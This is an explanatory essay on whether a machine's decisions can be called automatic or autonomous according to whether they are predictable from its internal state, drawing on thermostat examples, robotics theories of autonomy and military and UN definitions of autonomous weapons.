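# Automatic or autonomous: can a machine's decisions be predicted from its internal state?

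## What the prediction test says

An *automatic* machine carries out a procedure that its builders laid down, while an *autonomous* machine governs itself, in some sense that writers dispute. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces "autonomy" to the Greek *nomos*, law, and "automaton" to a Greek word for movement. Calling a coffee machine automatic is uncontroversial, but writers disagree about machines whose behaviour changes with use, such as a robot that improves its grip by practice or a program trained on examples.

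The prediction test is one proposal for drawing the line. Take an engineer who knows a machine's internal state and its environment, and ask whether she can work out what it will do next. If she can, the decision is automatic. If she can't, then something the machine learned from experience shaped the decision, and the decision is autonomous. ("Decision" here means only that the machine does one of several things it could do. It implies no thought.)

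That is really two claims:

- If an engineer can predict a decision from the machine's internal state and environment, the decision is automatic.
- If such a prediction fails, learned experience shaped the decision.

The claim about predicted decisions is close to a definition of "automatic", so a critic would have to argue that the word is more useful with a different meaning. The claim about failed predictions is about causes. If an engineer predicts a decision wrongly or can't predict it at all, the claim implies something about the machine's past, and a single counterexample would refute it.

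### A machine as a state and a rule

Automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract machines, supplies a description that makes both claims precise enough to check. At any moment a machine has an internal state *s*, which is everything stored in it that can affect what it does next, including memory and learned values. It receives an input *e* from its environment. A transition rule *f* then gives the next internal state, and an action rule *g* gives the action:

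*s′ = f(s, e)*

*a = g(s, e)*

The machine's *design* is the machine as built, before any experience: the hardware, the program, any rule for learning, and the starting value of the state, *s₀*.

A thermostat with a fixed threshold is about the simplest case. Its internal state *s* is one number, 20 °C, and its input is the room temperature *T*. The transition rule keeps the state constant (*s′ = s*), and the action rule turns the heating on whenever *T* is below *s*. Because the state never changes, the thermostat will still heat at 19 °C and not at 21 °C in ten years.

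Another thermostat also starts with its threshold *s* at 20, but changes it after occupants' corrections. Its inputs are the room temperature *T* and a correction *c*, the number of degrees by which an occupant turns the dial away from the current threshold (zero if nobody touches it). The thermostat heats when *T* is below *s + c*, so the correction takes effect immediately. It then shifts its threshold by half the correction, to *s′ = s + c/2*.

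Suppose she turns the dial to 22 three evenings in a row. On Monday the correction is 2, and the threshold rises from 20 to 21. On Tuesday a correction of 1 raises it to 21.5, and on Wednesday a correction of 0.5 raises it to 21.75. On Thursday nobody touches the dial, the room is at 21.5 degrees, and the heating comes on. A week earlier, the same thermostat would have left the heating off at that temperature.

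Both thermostats are *deterministic*, which means that the same internal state and the same input always lead to the same next state and the same action. Learning doesn't change that. In a *random* machine, the state and input together determine only the probability of each outcome. If the fixed thermostat were fitted with a radioactive source and a counter that made it skip one heating cycle in ten at random, the best possible forecast on a cold night would be a nine in ten chance that it heats.

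A machine's choices can look random even when they are predictable from its internal state. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. To make the choice look random, the builder could cut a list of random numbers into a cog wheel, use the exact nanosecond at which the coin drops, or use a quantum event. In terms of the two rules above, the list on the wheel is part of *s*, the timing of the coin is part of *e*, and only the quantum event lies outside both. If the automaton used the wheel, an engineer who could see it would predict every choice, even if the crowd saw no pattern.

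*Learning* is a lasting change in the internal state or the transition rule, caused by experience, that changes later behaviour in a way guided by examples or by the results of earlier behaviour. One version of Hadley's automaton drinks on every other coin, so its response to the same input depends on earlier inputs. This is *history-dependence*, and learning is one kind of it. The automaton has learned nothing, because its cog turns regardless of how the last performance was received, whereas the thermostat's threshold moves because an occupant found the room too cold.

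The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's much-quoted definition of learning, which appears in *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), is stricter than the broader one. Under his definition, a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience. A thermostat that a child had trained to keep the house at 12 degrees would count as having learned under the broader definition, but under Mitchell's the answer would depend on whose comfort was used to measure its performance.

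Some writers treat a change of rule as more than a change of state. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes and criticises Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires an agent that can change its own internal states and adds that it may also have some ability to change its own transition rules. For prediction, the difference is partly a matter of how one describes the machine. If the thermostat came to move by a quarter of each correction instead of half, one could call that a new *f*, or one could store the fraction in *s*, next to the threshold, and keep *f* as it was.

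### Neither claim follows from the other

Even if every predictable decision is automatic, an unpredictable decision can be automatic too. If a thermostat skips cycles at random, nobody can predict which ones it will skip, yet it has learned nothing, and its threshold has been 20 since it left the factory. The claim about failed predictions is therefore false of this machine. The claim about predicted decisions is unaffected, because it covers only the cases that the engineer predicts correctly. The two claims probably look like one because people infer "if not predictable, then not automatic" from "if predictable, then automatic". That inference is invalid, just as "if it's a dog, it's an animal" doesn't imply "if it's not a dog, it's not an animal".

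Someone could also accept the claim about failed predictions and reject the claim about predicted decisions. Suppose a building contains only the fixed thermostat and the learning one. If an engineer there has the drawings, reads the room temperature and the dial correctly, and makes no slips, her prediction can fail only because a threshold has moved. In that building, a failed prediction does reveal learning. Now suppose she opens the case, reads 21.75 and correctly predicts that the heating will come on. Someone could still hold that the decision is autonomous because three evenings of corrections produced it, and that her knowing about them changes nothing.

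The claim about failed predictions is equivalent to saying that an engineer can predict every decision that experience did not shape, which is a strong claim. Jiménez (2017), in *Software tools for the cognitive development of autonomous robots*, calls purely reactive control the most predictable kind, because a programmer has fixed the response to every foreseen input in advance. But he also describes robots whose complex behaviour emerges from many simple, interconnected programs. He writes that their predictability disappears as the system grows, and he doesn't attribute this to learning.

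### Where the learned threshold belongs

The result of the prediction test depends on what counts as "internal state". On Thursday evening, the learning thermostat turns the heating on when the room is at 21.5 degrees. An engineer who has only the drawings knows that the threshold started at 20, so she predicts that the heating will stay off. Because her prediction fails, the decision counts as autonomous under the test, and this seems to be for the right reason, since learned experience did shape the decision. But her colleague, who has read the stored threshold, correctly predicts that the heating will come on, so the same decision also counts as automatic.

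| What the engineer knows besides the present input | Fixed thermostat | Learning thermostat | Thermostat with random skips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The design only | Predicts correctly | Goes wrong in rooms from 20 up to 21.75 degrees | Can give only the odds |
| The design and the present internal state | Predicts correctly | Predicts correctly | Can give only the odds |
| The design and every past input | Predicts correctly | Predicts correctly | Can give only the odds |

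Every decision of the learning thermostat is automatic if "internal state" means everything stored in the machine, because that includes the learned threshold. If the phrase means only what the builders put in, the threshold is excluded and some of the decisions are autonomous. Others are still automatic, because the engineer with the drawings can predict them without knowing the learned threshold. In a room at 15 degrees, for example, the thermostat turns on the heat whether its threshold is 20 or 21.75. The test therefore classifies individual decisions, and one machine can make both kinds in a single day.

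"Environment" has a similar ambiguity, since it can mean only the present input or include past inputs as well. From the present input alone, the engineer with the drawings can't predict what the machine will do. If she also has a log of every turn of the dial, she can work out the state without opening the case. She applies the transition rule once for each evening, *s₃ = f(f(f(s₀, e₁), e₂), e₃)*, which gives 21, then 21.5, then 21.75.

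In the two equations, *s* is most naturally read in the wide sense, in which the internal state is everything stored. In that sense, however, the engineer already knows the results of learning, so it is unclear how a failed prediction could be evidence of learning from experience. The narrow sense avoids this problem, but the test assumes that the engineer knows the machine's state when it makes the decision, and she can't know that from the design alone.

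### Where the test comes from

The full test, with both claims, has no known single author. It combines ideas from several writers, some of whom would reject the combination.

Hadley comes closest to the claim about predicted decisions. His automata obey deterministic classical physics, and their actions can be predicted "by an engineer with sufficient knowledge of the workings". He adds that the engineer must know the internal design as well as the internal state, a condition that the usual wording of the test omits. But he is writing about free will, and his description of an automaton doesn't involve learning. He also insists that predictability, randomness and indeterminism are separate ideas and that a builder can combine them in any way, which makes it hard to conclude anything definite from a failed prediction.

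Other sources link learning to autonomy. Spiegel observes that learning algorithms work quite independently of their programmers and users and are more autonomous than a coffee machine, though she sees no absolute boundary. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* grants machine learning "relative" autonomy. Both start from the fact that a system learns, rather than inferring this from someone's failure to predict what it does.

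In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) rejected unpredictability as a mark of autonomy. They argued that dogs and chess computers are equally deterministic on the standard scientific view, so the dog's apparent autonomy must have some other source. In their account, autonomy comes from having the right kinds of goals and choosing among them, though autonomous entities can also learn and be taught.

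### What people want the distinction for

Lundgren and Wood argue that how good a definition is depends on what someone needs it for, and people need this one for rather different purposes.

One use of the word "autonomous" is to describe machines that an engineer must treat differently from others, and where she draws the line depends on her problem. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, wants to work out what a self-driving car has to perceive and know, so she reserves "autonomous" for systems that choose actions rationally based on their beliefs. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes up a distinction from Johnson and Verdicchio, on which a machine is automated if its builders settle the whole execution in advance, and autonomous if inputs determine its course in real time. Read literally, that makes even the fixed thermostat autonomous, since the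 room's temperature determines whether it heats. Lundgren and Wood doubt that there is a sharp line and prefer a sliding scale. They also hold that machines only ever execute processes, so every machine is automatic in the sense that matters to people who draw the line.

People also want to distinguish automatic from autonomous systems so that they can assign responsibility. Suppose the heating bill doubles over a winter. If the thermostat's decisions were automatic, the occupants would naturally blame the manufacturer, whose engineers could have predicted the increase. If the decisions came from experience, the manufacturer can reply that the occupants supplied it. The answer matters little for a thermostat, but Spiegel's examples of autonomous systems include surgical robots and war drones, and she thinks that learning systems already raise questions of responsibility that are hard to answer.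 *The Start Button Problem* argues against settling such questions by calling a system autonomous. A robot factory that works around a missing part counts as autonomous on Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction, yet what its robots do still doesn't seem to have the character of an action.

The test's remaining use is in judging claims about machine minds. People often deny that a machine thinks or chooses because "it only does what it was programmed to do." Hadley thinks that building a machine its own engineer can't predict doesn't answer this objection, because even a box of cogs can be unpredictable to anyone who hasn't seen inside. He also thinks that people who deny free will to a fairground automaton but grant it to a pickpocket are acting on little more than prejudice until they can name a test that distinguishes the two.

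## Automatic and autonomous machines in robotics and artificial life

Roboticists have called their machines autonomous for decades without agreeing on what the word means. In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Smithers (1997) complained that people in artificial intelligence, robotics and artificial life (the study of life by building artificial systems that behave like living things) did not use the word for a single concept. He thought that whenever they used it to draw a distinction, other terms were more precise. Several researchers have tried to define it better, but their definitions conflict even for very simple machines.

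W. Grey Walter's electromechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, built around 1950, make good test cases. Emmeche (2001) describes how they worked in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* Each tortoise had a photocell, a touch switch, two radio tubes and two motors, one for crawling and one for steering. In the dark, the steering kept turning while the tortoise crawled, so it wandered in loops and its photocell pointed in every direction in turn. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light started the steering again at double speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

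The charger stood in a brightly lit box. A tortoise with a full battery approached the box but swerved away at the entrance because the light was too strong. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the photocell eventually lost sensitivity, so the same light no longer triggered the swerve, and the tortoise drove in and recharged. Walter wrote that his machines gave "an eerie impression of purposefulness, independence and spontaneity". But an engineer with the circuit diagram, a light meter and a voltmeter could probably have predicted what a tortoise would do next, because the battery's charge was part of the tortoise's internal state and the tortoise never learned anything.

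### Motivation and control

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, wanted one theory for animals and robots. In *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, McFarland and Bösser (1993) analyse animals, humans and autonomous robots as control systems that manage several tasks. They argue that biology gives a better understanding of intelligence and rationality than traditional artificial intelligence does.

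McFarland distinguishes an automaton from an autonomous agent. An automaton, which may be an animal or a robot, follows a particular behavioural rule whenever it is in a particular state. An autonomous agent controls itself and has motivation. *Autonomy*, a lecture slide from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), makes the same distinction and defines motivation as a reversible internal process that causes changes in behaviour. Hunger, for example, builds up, changes what an animal does, and goes away after a meal.

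A tortoise seems to be both an automaton and an autonomous agent. It is an automaton because it follows a rule that depends on its state. But its battery charge falls and rises again, which changes how it responds to a bright light, and this is roughly what the slide means by motivation. The equation *a = g(s, e)* describes every deterministic machine, including any with motives. State-dependent behaviour therefore can't separate automata from autonomous agents, so the distinction must depend on self-control.

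Self-control here means freedom from control by others, as autonomy does in everyday usage. An agent such as a radio-controlled car can behave in complicated ways while someone else controls everything it does. McFarland and the robotics textbook *Understanding Intelligence* both distinguish self-control from self-sufficiency. A rover with solar panels might never need anyone to charge it, but it isn't autonomous if an operator steers it round every rock.

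Outsiders can sometimes predict what a machine will do without controlling it. Someone who measures a tortoise's battery with a voltmeter can predict whether it will enter a bright box, but the tortoise's own circuits still steer it. Someone who doesn't know how full the battery is will have trouble both predicting the tortoise and luring it into the box. McFarland's contrast therefore supports only the practical claim that outsiders who can't observe an agent's motivation will often predict and steer it badly. It doesn't support the prediction test, in which the engineer knows the internal state from the start.

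Control and autonomy can even coexist. Wheeler's *Autonomy* adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings so that its own mechanisms lead it to act predictably. The agent still has its basic claim to autonomy. For example, a shopkeeper who puts sweets by the till has some control over her customers, but few people would call them automata.

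### Looking after oneself and making one's own laws

Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, draws on biology for a definition that relates a system's intelligence to whether its behaviour contributes to its own maintenance. Behaviour becomes more intelligent, and copes with more pressures from the surroundings, when the system can create and use representations, which he doesn't restrict to formal expressions that are true or false. A tortoise's trips to the charger would presumably count as self-maintenance, because the tortoise would stop without them. A thermostat maintains the room, and even if it learns to keep the temperature exactly right, it does nothing for its own upkeep. A robot could learn to maintain itself, but under this definition its self-maintenance would count as intelligent however it acquired the skill.

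The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined autonomy much more strictly. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) explains that in Maturana and Varela's theory, a living system is autonomous because it continually produces its own components. Ordinary self-regulating machines hold a single variable such as temperature steady, whereas a living system holds its own organisation steady. The tortoise keeps its battery charged, but its tubes and motors came from Walter's workshop and it can't make new ones.

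Ziemke and Sharkey side with this view and apply it to robots that learn or evolve. A robot may organise its own control system, and perhaps part of its body, by interacting with its environment, but a human designer sets up the process, starts it and judges whether it has succeeded. One of their examples is a robot that follows the song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does to find a mate. The robot has no life to which finding a cricket would contribute, and only an observer can call its behaviour a success.

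This is partly right, but it makes "autonomous" mean something close to "alive". That would be a reasonable use of the word, though it doesn't help much in sorting machines, because all the machines anyone is likely to ask about fall into the same category.

Smithers also wanted to bring the word "autonomy" back into line with its use in other fields. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, he argued, autonomy means making one's own laws and having an identity of one's own, so an agent that only regulates itself is not autonomous. The places where people live and work have a stable large-scale structure, but their details vary constantly, so a robot there will often meet situations it has never experienced. Smithers thought that only a robot that made its own laws could deal with them effectively, and he wanted to reserve the word for such robots, which nobody had yet built. His argument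 assumes that the robot's surroundings are unpredictable, but it doesn't require the robot itself to be.

It is hard to say when a machine would qualify as autonomous. The fixed thermostat only regulates. The learning thermostat sets its own threshold, which looks a little like legislating, but it does so by a rule set at the factory. If a later model could also adjust how far it moves the threshold after each correction, its builders would have had to supply a rule for that adjustment too. Whether that model had made a new law or applied an old one would depend partly on how we describe it, just as the same change can be described as a new transition rule or a new state.

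Jakob von Uexküll, the biologist who introduced the idea of the *Umwelt*, thought that no machine could be autonomous. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, he wrote in 1928 that machines follow rules that people have built into them and that only people can change. He also argued that an organism's response to a stimulus depends on a basis of reaction that its history has created. In his view, machines have no such basis because it has to grow, and machines don't grow.

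This second argument is an early version of the idea that a creature's past separates it from a machine. It is out of date as a claim about all machines. Even a thermostat acquires a small historical basis of reaction after three evenings of corrections, which change its threshold without anyone opening the case. The objection that the rules are of human origin is harder to answer, because people did write the learning rule. But that objection is about where a machine's rules come from, and it could apply even to a machine that learns all day.

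### Boden's three dimensions

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought that people disagreed about autonomy because they were treating several questions as one. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) starts from two conflicting intuitions. According to one, a creature is less autonomous if its environment dictates what it does. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had described an ant's erratic path as a series of simple, immediate reactions to obstacles on the ground, so the terrain seems to control the ant. The other intuition came from newer work in robotics by researchers who had given up detailed planning and let their machines react to the world directly. They regarded a robot that follows its programmer's plan as a mere puppet.

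Boden's solution is that autonomy isn't all-or-nothing. She distinguishes three aspects of how a system controls its behaviour, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Experience.* A system may respond to the present state of the world directly, or inner mechanisms that depend partly on its own history may mediate the response.
- *Self-generation.* The system may have generated those mechanisms itself, or someone outside may have imposed them.
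- *Reflection.* The system may be able to reflect on its mechanisms, or to modify them selectively in the light of its general interests or the particular problem.

The more experience and self-generation a system has, the more autonomous it is. Intuitions about the ant and the planning robot clash because the ant falls short on experience and the robot on self-generation. Both intuitions can be right, since they concern different shortcomings.

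Experience matters to Boden because it makes agents individual. Wheeler explains that two agents identical at "birth" can come to respond differently to the same surroundings if they have learned from different histories. For example, two learning thermostats from the same production line would respond differently after a winter in different flats. Wheeler takes this dimension of autonomy to concern learning within a lifetime, but Boden's wording covers any dependence on history. Hadley's every-other-coin automaton would have some autonomy on this dimension under Boden's wording and none under Wheeler's reading. Wheeler's reading is probably better, because it is doubtful that anyone would call the automaton more autonomous for counting coins.

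Boden distinguishes this from self-generation, which sounds similar but refers to behaviour that emerges from a system's own organisation without being written into the design. Her main example is Craig Reynolds's computer model of flocking, made up of simple units called Boids. Each Boid keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its speed and direction to the average of its neighbours, and moves towards the centre of the neighbours it perceives. A flock of Boids will divide at an obstacle, flow around it and re-form on the far side, even though flocks are not part of any rule and no Boid needs to have learned anything.

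She also describes simulated insect-like robots whose control networks evolve over many generations. If a robot's task doesn't require whiskers, evolution may remove the links between the whiskers and the network, and the eyes may take over the vacant units, an arrangement the designers didn't plan. But self-organisation can't be enough for autonomy, since, as Wheeler points out, slime moulds and certain chemical reactions also organise themselves.

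These lifelike systems have some claim to self-generation, but they do worst on reflection, to which they have almost no claim. Many people regard conscious deliberation as the core of human autonomy, and Boden accepts that for the sake of argument. She says artificial ants can't help explain it, and neither can neural networks on their own, since even their supporters largely agreed that conscious thought needs a step-by-step process. In her view, the most helpful models came from older artificial intelligence, which worked with explicit plans and goals on several levels.

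That combination makes it difficult to rank systems by autonomy. Wheeler pictures the three dimensions as axes of an "autonomy space", in which each system has a position. If one machine scores at least as high as another on every axis, and higher on one, it is clearly the more autonomous. But if an evolved robot scores higher on self-generation and a planning program scores higher on reflection, ranking them requires deciding how much each axis counts, and Boden offers no weights. The prediction test avoids this problem by giving a yes or no for each decision, but it ignores most of what she thought mattered.

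Wheeler's own objection is that the space leaves something out. He thinks full autonomy also requires a life-plan that the agent has worked out for itself and can change in response to what happens to it and what it finds out. Boden hints at this by emphasising distinctive learning histories and the ability to revise one's own mechanisms, but doesn't explain it. Wheeler thinks that explaining what makes a plan the agent's own requires an account of the self. One common suggestion is that a self consists partly of the desires, values and beliefs by which an agent approves of some things and prefers them to others. On this view, an autonomous agent would plan its life by these attitudes and revise them as it learned more.

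How much this weakens Boden's account depends on what the account is used for. Wheeler asks what it would take for a superintelligent machine to pursue goals that diverge radically from human ones, and the origin of the machine's goals is clearly central to that question. Someone comparing insect-like robots does not need to consider life-plans. Wheeler also asks whether further mechanical features could supply the missing capacities and so add new dimensions to the space, which suggests that he regards Boden's account as incomplete more than mistaken.

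### What the designer didn't know

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig offer a simpler criterion in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's knowledge, determines its behaviour. One of their examples is a vacuum-cleaning agent that learns where and when dirt tends to appear. They want such agents because a designer's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and an agent that learns can make up for it. They still recommend giving an agent some built-in knowledge, since without any it would at first have to act at random.

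Of these accounts, this one comes closest to the part of the prediction test that concerns learning. Like Boden's, it is a matter of degree. The learning thermostat's threshold comes partly from the occupants' corrections and partly from the factory setting of 20 degrees.

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, the control engineer Antsaklis also starts from the limits of a designer's knowledge, but he argues that nobody should call a system autonomous without saying for what goals and under what uncertainties. He defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals *G* under a set of uncertainties *U* if it can achieve every goal in *G*, in the presence of every uncertainty in *U*, without outside intervention.

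The definition includes uncertainty because autonomy would be pointless without it. If designers had perfect knowledge of a system and its environment, Antsaklis says, they could program it in advance to reach any achievable goal, and it could carry out its instructions without measuring the results. A heating engineer who knew every cold night and every open window of the coming winter could replace the thermostat with a timer. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, reports that engineers and computer scientists similarly see autonomy as the next step after automation, which largely meant anticipating every eventuality and programming for it.

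Antsaklis then proposes a measure of the level of autonomy:

*L = (measure of G) × (measure of U)*

A car's cruise control has one goal, to keep a roughly constant speed, despite slopes, wind and a cold engine. Ordinary cruise control has a low degree of autonomy because it fails if the road gets too steep. A version that used a camera to detect a hill ahead and changed gear early would be more autonomous, since it would reach the same goal under more uncertainties. A city car needs far more autonomy than an airport train, although their goals are similar, because the train runs on fixed rails that passengers can't normally cross, while the car has to deal with pedestrians, weather and other drivers.

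Comparisons like these don't need numbers, because one set of goals or uncertainties is plainly larger than the other. The product's meaning is less clear when two machines do quite different things. Deciding whether a cruise control is more autonomous than a thermostat would require a common scale for speed-keeping and room-heating, which the product doesn't provide.

Antsaklis deliberately defines autonomy without specifying how a system achieves it. Learning is only one way to raise a system's level of autonomy, along with feedback, planning and fault detection.

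An engineer may be able to predict a machine's decisions even if its designer didn't know what conditions it would face. The designer of a cruise control doesn't know which hills a car will meet, but an engineer in the passenger seat who knows the set speed, the present speed and the slope can say whether the throttle will open. Antsaklis's remark about perfect knowledge concerns what people knew when they built the machine, so it doesn't support the prediction test, which depends on what an engineer knows when the machine decides.

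### Prediction, learning or neither

The table applies the six definitions to the two thermostats and to Walter's tortoises.

| Definition of autonomy | Fixed thermostat | Learning thermostat | Tortoise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McFarland and Bösser: self-control and motivation | Automaton | Probably an automaton | Unclear, since its battery works rather like hunger |
| Steels: behaviour that maintains the system | No | No | Yes, because it recharges itself |
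| Smithers: making one's own laws | No | Doubtful | No |
| Boden: experience, self-generation, reflection | Hardly any | Some, from experience | A little, if battery charge counts as history |
| Russell and Norvig: experience over the designer's knowledge | None | Some | None |
| Antsaklis: goals reached under uncertainty | Some | More, once the occupants stop correcting it | Some |

None of the six bases the distinction on prediction, although some military definitions do refer to it. Uexküll's favourite example, the tick, shows that autonomy does not require unpredictability. A tick hangs on a branch until it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. The touch of hair sets it crawling, and the warmth of skin makes it bore in and drink. Uexküll regarded the tick as an autonomous subject, and he also thought that the poverty of its world guaranteed "the unfailing certainty of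 her actions".

In *Autonomy Without Independence*, Wyland proposes animal training as a model for designing robots. He argues that a robot in an open environment should be autonomous but not independent, because independence implies unpredictability and an unpredictable machine can't serve as an agent. A sheepdog, for example, decides for itself how to get round the flock, but it would be little use to a shepherd who couldn't rely on what it would do.

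Other writers connect autonomy and predictability, but as cause and effect. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, expects the cognitive processes of machines to become increasingly alien to people, while service robots need more and more autonomy to cope with unpredictable human behavior. Wheeler mentions agents that deliberately leave a choice to chance so that a rival can't anticipate it. Jiménez says that a robot's short-term decisions are generally easy to trace or even predict, but its long-term decisions are harder because a planner can combine many possible actions. A long plan can be hard to foresee whether the robot learned those actions or a programmer supplied them.

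Only Russell and Norvig treat learning as the mark of autonomy. Boden makes it part of one of her three dimensions, and the remaining definitions use neither learning nor prediction. Even Russell and Norvig's criterion doesn't fit well with a test by prediction. Suppose the factory ships a fixed thermostat with its threshold at 21.75 degrees, because a designer correctly guessed what the occupants would like. As long as nobody turns the dial on the learning thermostat, the two will heat a room identically from Thursday onwards. Russell and Norvig would still distinguish them, because only one got its threshold from experience. But an engineer who opens both cases will read 21.75 in each and predict both machines equally well. She would have to look at their histories to find out which one learned its threshold.

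## Predictability in military and legal definitions of autonomy

From 2011 until 2022, British military doctrine distinguished automated from autonomous machines partly by predictability. In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the Ministry of Defence described an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. An autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. The ministry repeated these definitions in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017).

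Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to watch a bridge until dark. Her staff can predict that it will spend the afternoon near the bridge and then fly home, but perhaps not whether it will pass a rain cloud on the left or the right. How well they can predict its behavior depends partly on their level of abstraction, meaning how much detail they want.

The British definitions resemble the prediction test, under which predictable decisions are automatic, but the ministry made the converse claim that automated systems are predictable. It wrote only that an autonomous system's individual actions *may* not be predictable, so an aircraft that understood its orders and always acted predictably would still have been autonomous. The ministry also associated unpredictable actions with understanding the commander's intent, not with learning.

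Its account of automated systems is incomplete too, because it mentions a machine's rules but not its internal state. The learning thermostat would count as automated, because it follows pre-defined rules and doesn't understand anyone's intent. But someone who knows these rules but not its threshold can't predict whether it will heat a room at 21 degrees.

Other governments and alliances also used predictability in their definitions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions. NATO defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous system as one that acts on acquired knowledge and follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". France argued in 2016 that a lethal autonomous weapon would most likely have to learn,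 because programmers can't foresee every situation in a military operation. It could then select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set, and would therefore be unpredictable. The French argument is that learning leads to unpredictability. It doesn't support the converse claim that the prediction test requires, which is that unpredictability shows a machine has learned.

### What happened to the British definition

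Hardly anything met the British definition, so the ministry could announce that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. It could still build weapons that chose their own targets without understanding anyone's intent. The campaign group Article 36 objected that such announcements could look progressive without restricting the government at all. In 2018, a House of Lords committee found the British definition out of step with those of the country's partners, whose definitions depended on whether a human intervened. France's definition was similarly narrow, covering only future weapons that no human supervised.

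In 2022 the ministry replaced the 2017 document with *UK Air Power*. Lundgren and Wood judge the new definition less strict than the old one but still narrower than the American one. The ministry's denial now covers only armed autonomous aircraft.

### Scharre's three classes

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sorts machines into three classes in *Army of None* (2018). An *automatic* machine, such as a mechanical thermostat, responds to its surroundings in a simple, immediate way that its user can easily predict. An *automated* machine, such as a programmable thermostat, may weigh several inputs, but its user can still trace how it reaches a result, at least in principle. An *autonomous* machine is complex enough that its user may not know how it will perform its task, even though they know what the task is.

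These classes depend on the user as well as the machine. An occupant who doesn't know that the learning thermostat moves its threshold by half of each correction might find its behaviour hard to trace, but an engineer with the drawings would find it easy. The same thermostat could then be autonomous for the occupant and automated for the engineer. This distinction may help an army decide how to train its operators, but it also means that a machine can become less autonomous when its user learns how it works, even if the machine itself hasn't changed.

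Scharre and Michael Horowitz had noted in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that some writers use "autonomous" more strictly, only for machines with self-direction, self-learning or emergent behaviour that nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code. This usage is closer to the prediction test than any of the official definitions are. But it doesn't require learning, since emergent behaviour can occur without it, as in Reynolds's flocking Boids. Inspecting the code also isn't the same as knowing the internal state, because the learning thermostat's threshold changes while its code stays the same.

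### Definitions without prediction

In Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, the US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can override count too. The definition doesn't mention learning, understanding or prediction, so a purely mechanical weapon could qualify.

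Lundgren and Wood think it covers missile interceptors that armed forces have used for decades, and even landmines, although the directive exempts mines from its rules. A simple landmine is predictable in one sense, because it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who lays it can't know who will step on it, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous weapons in general, saying that operators may not know exactly which target a weapon will strike, or where. In the equation *a = g(s, e)*, the soldier knows *g* and *s* but not the future input *e*. The engineer in the prediction test does know *e*, so a mine would be automatic under that test even though the soldier can't predict its victims.

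The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons addresses predictability through testing. Testers must check that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, and must test it again if machine learning later changes how it operates.

The United Nations began discussing predictability earlier. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's summary of the talks, some delegations called predictability a key issue in 2014, and in 2019 the group listed it as a potential characteristic of these weapons, along with self-adaptation and explainability.

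By the end of 2025, the group's working definition concerned only what a weapon does. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a similar definition. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report that cites AFP, gives the wording as identifying, selecting and engaging a target with force and without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood quote a version that also requires the attack to result in loss of life. They object that even a weapon designed to hit only equipment can kill, because debris may fall on people.

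The rest of the report also lost its references to predictability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the terms cut from the final text, and criticises Russia and the United States for insisting on changes that weakened the text. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility in areas including human judgment.

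In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This seems to involve some ability to predict those effects, though perhaps much less than would be needed to predict each of the weapon's actions.

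The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, so the agreed definition is not yet legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option.

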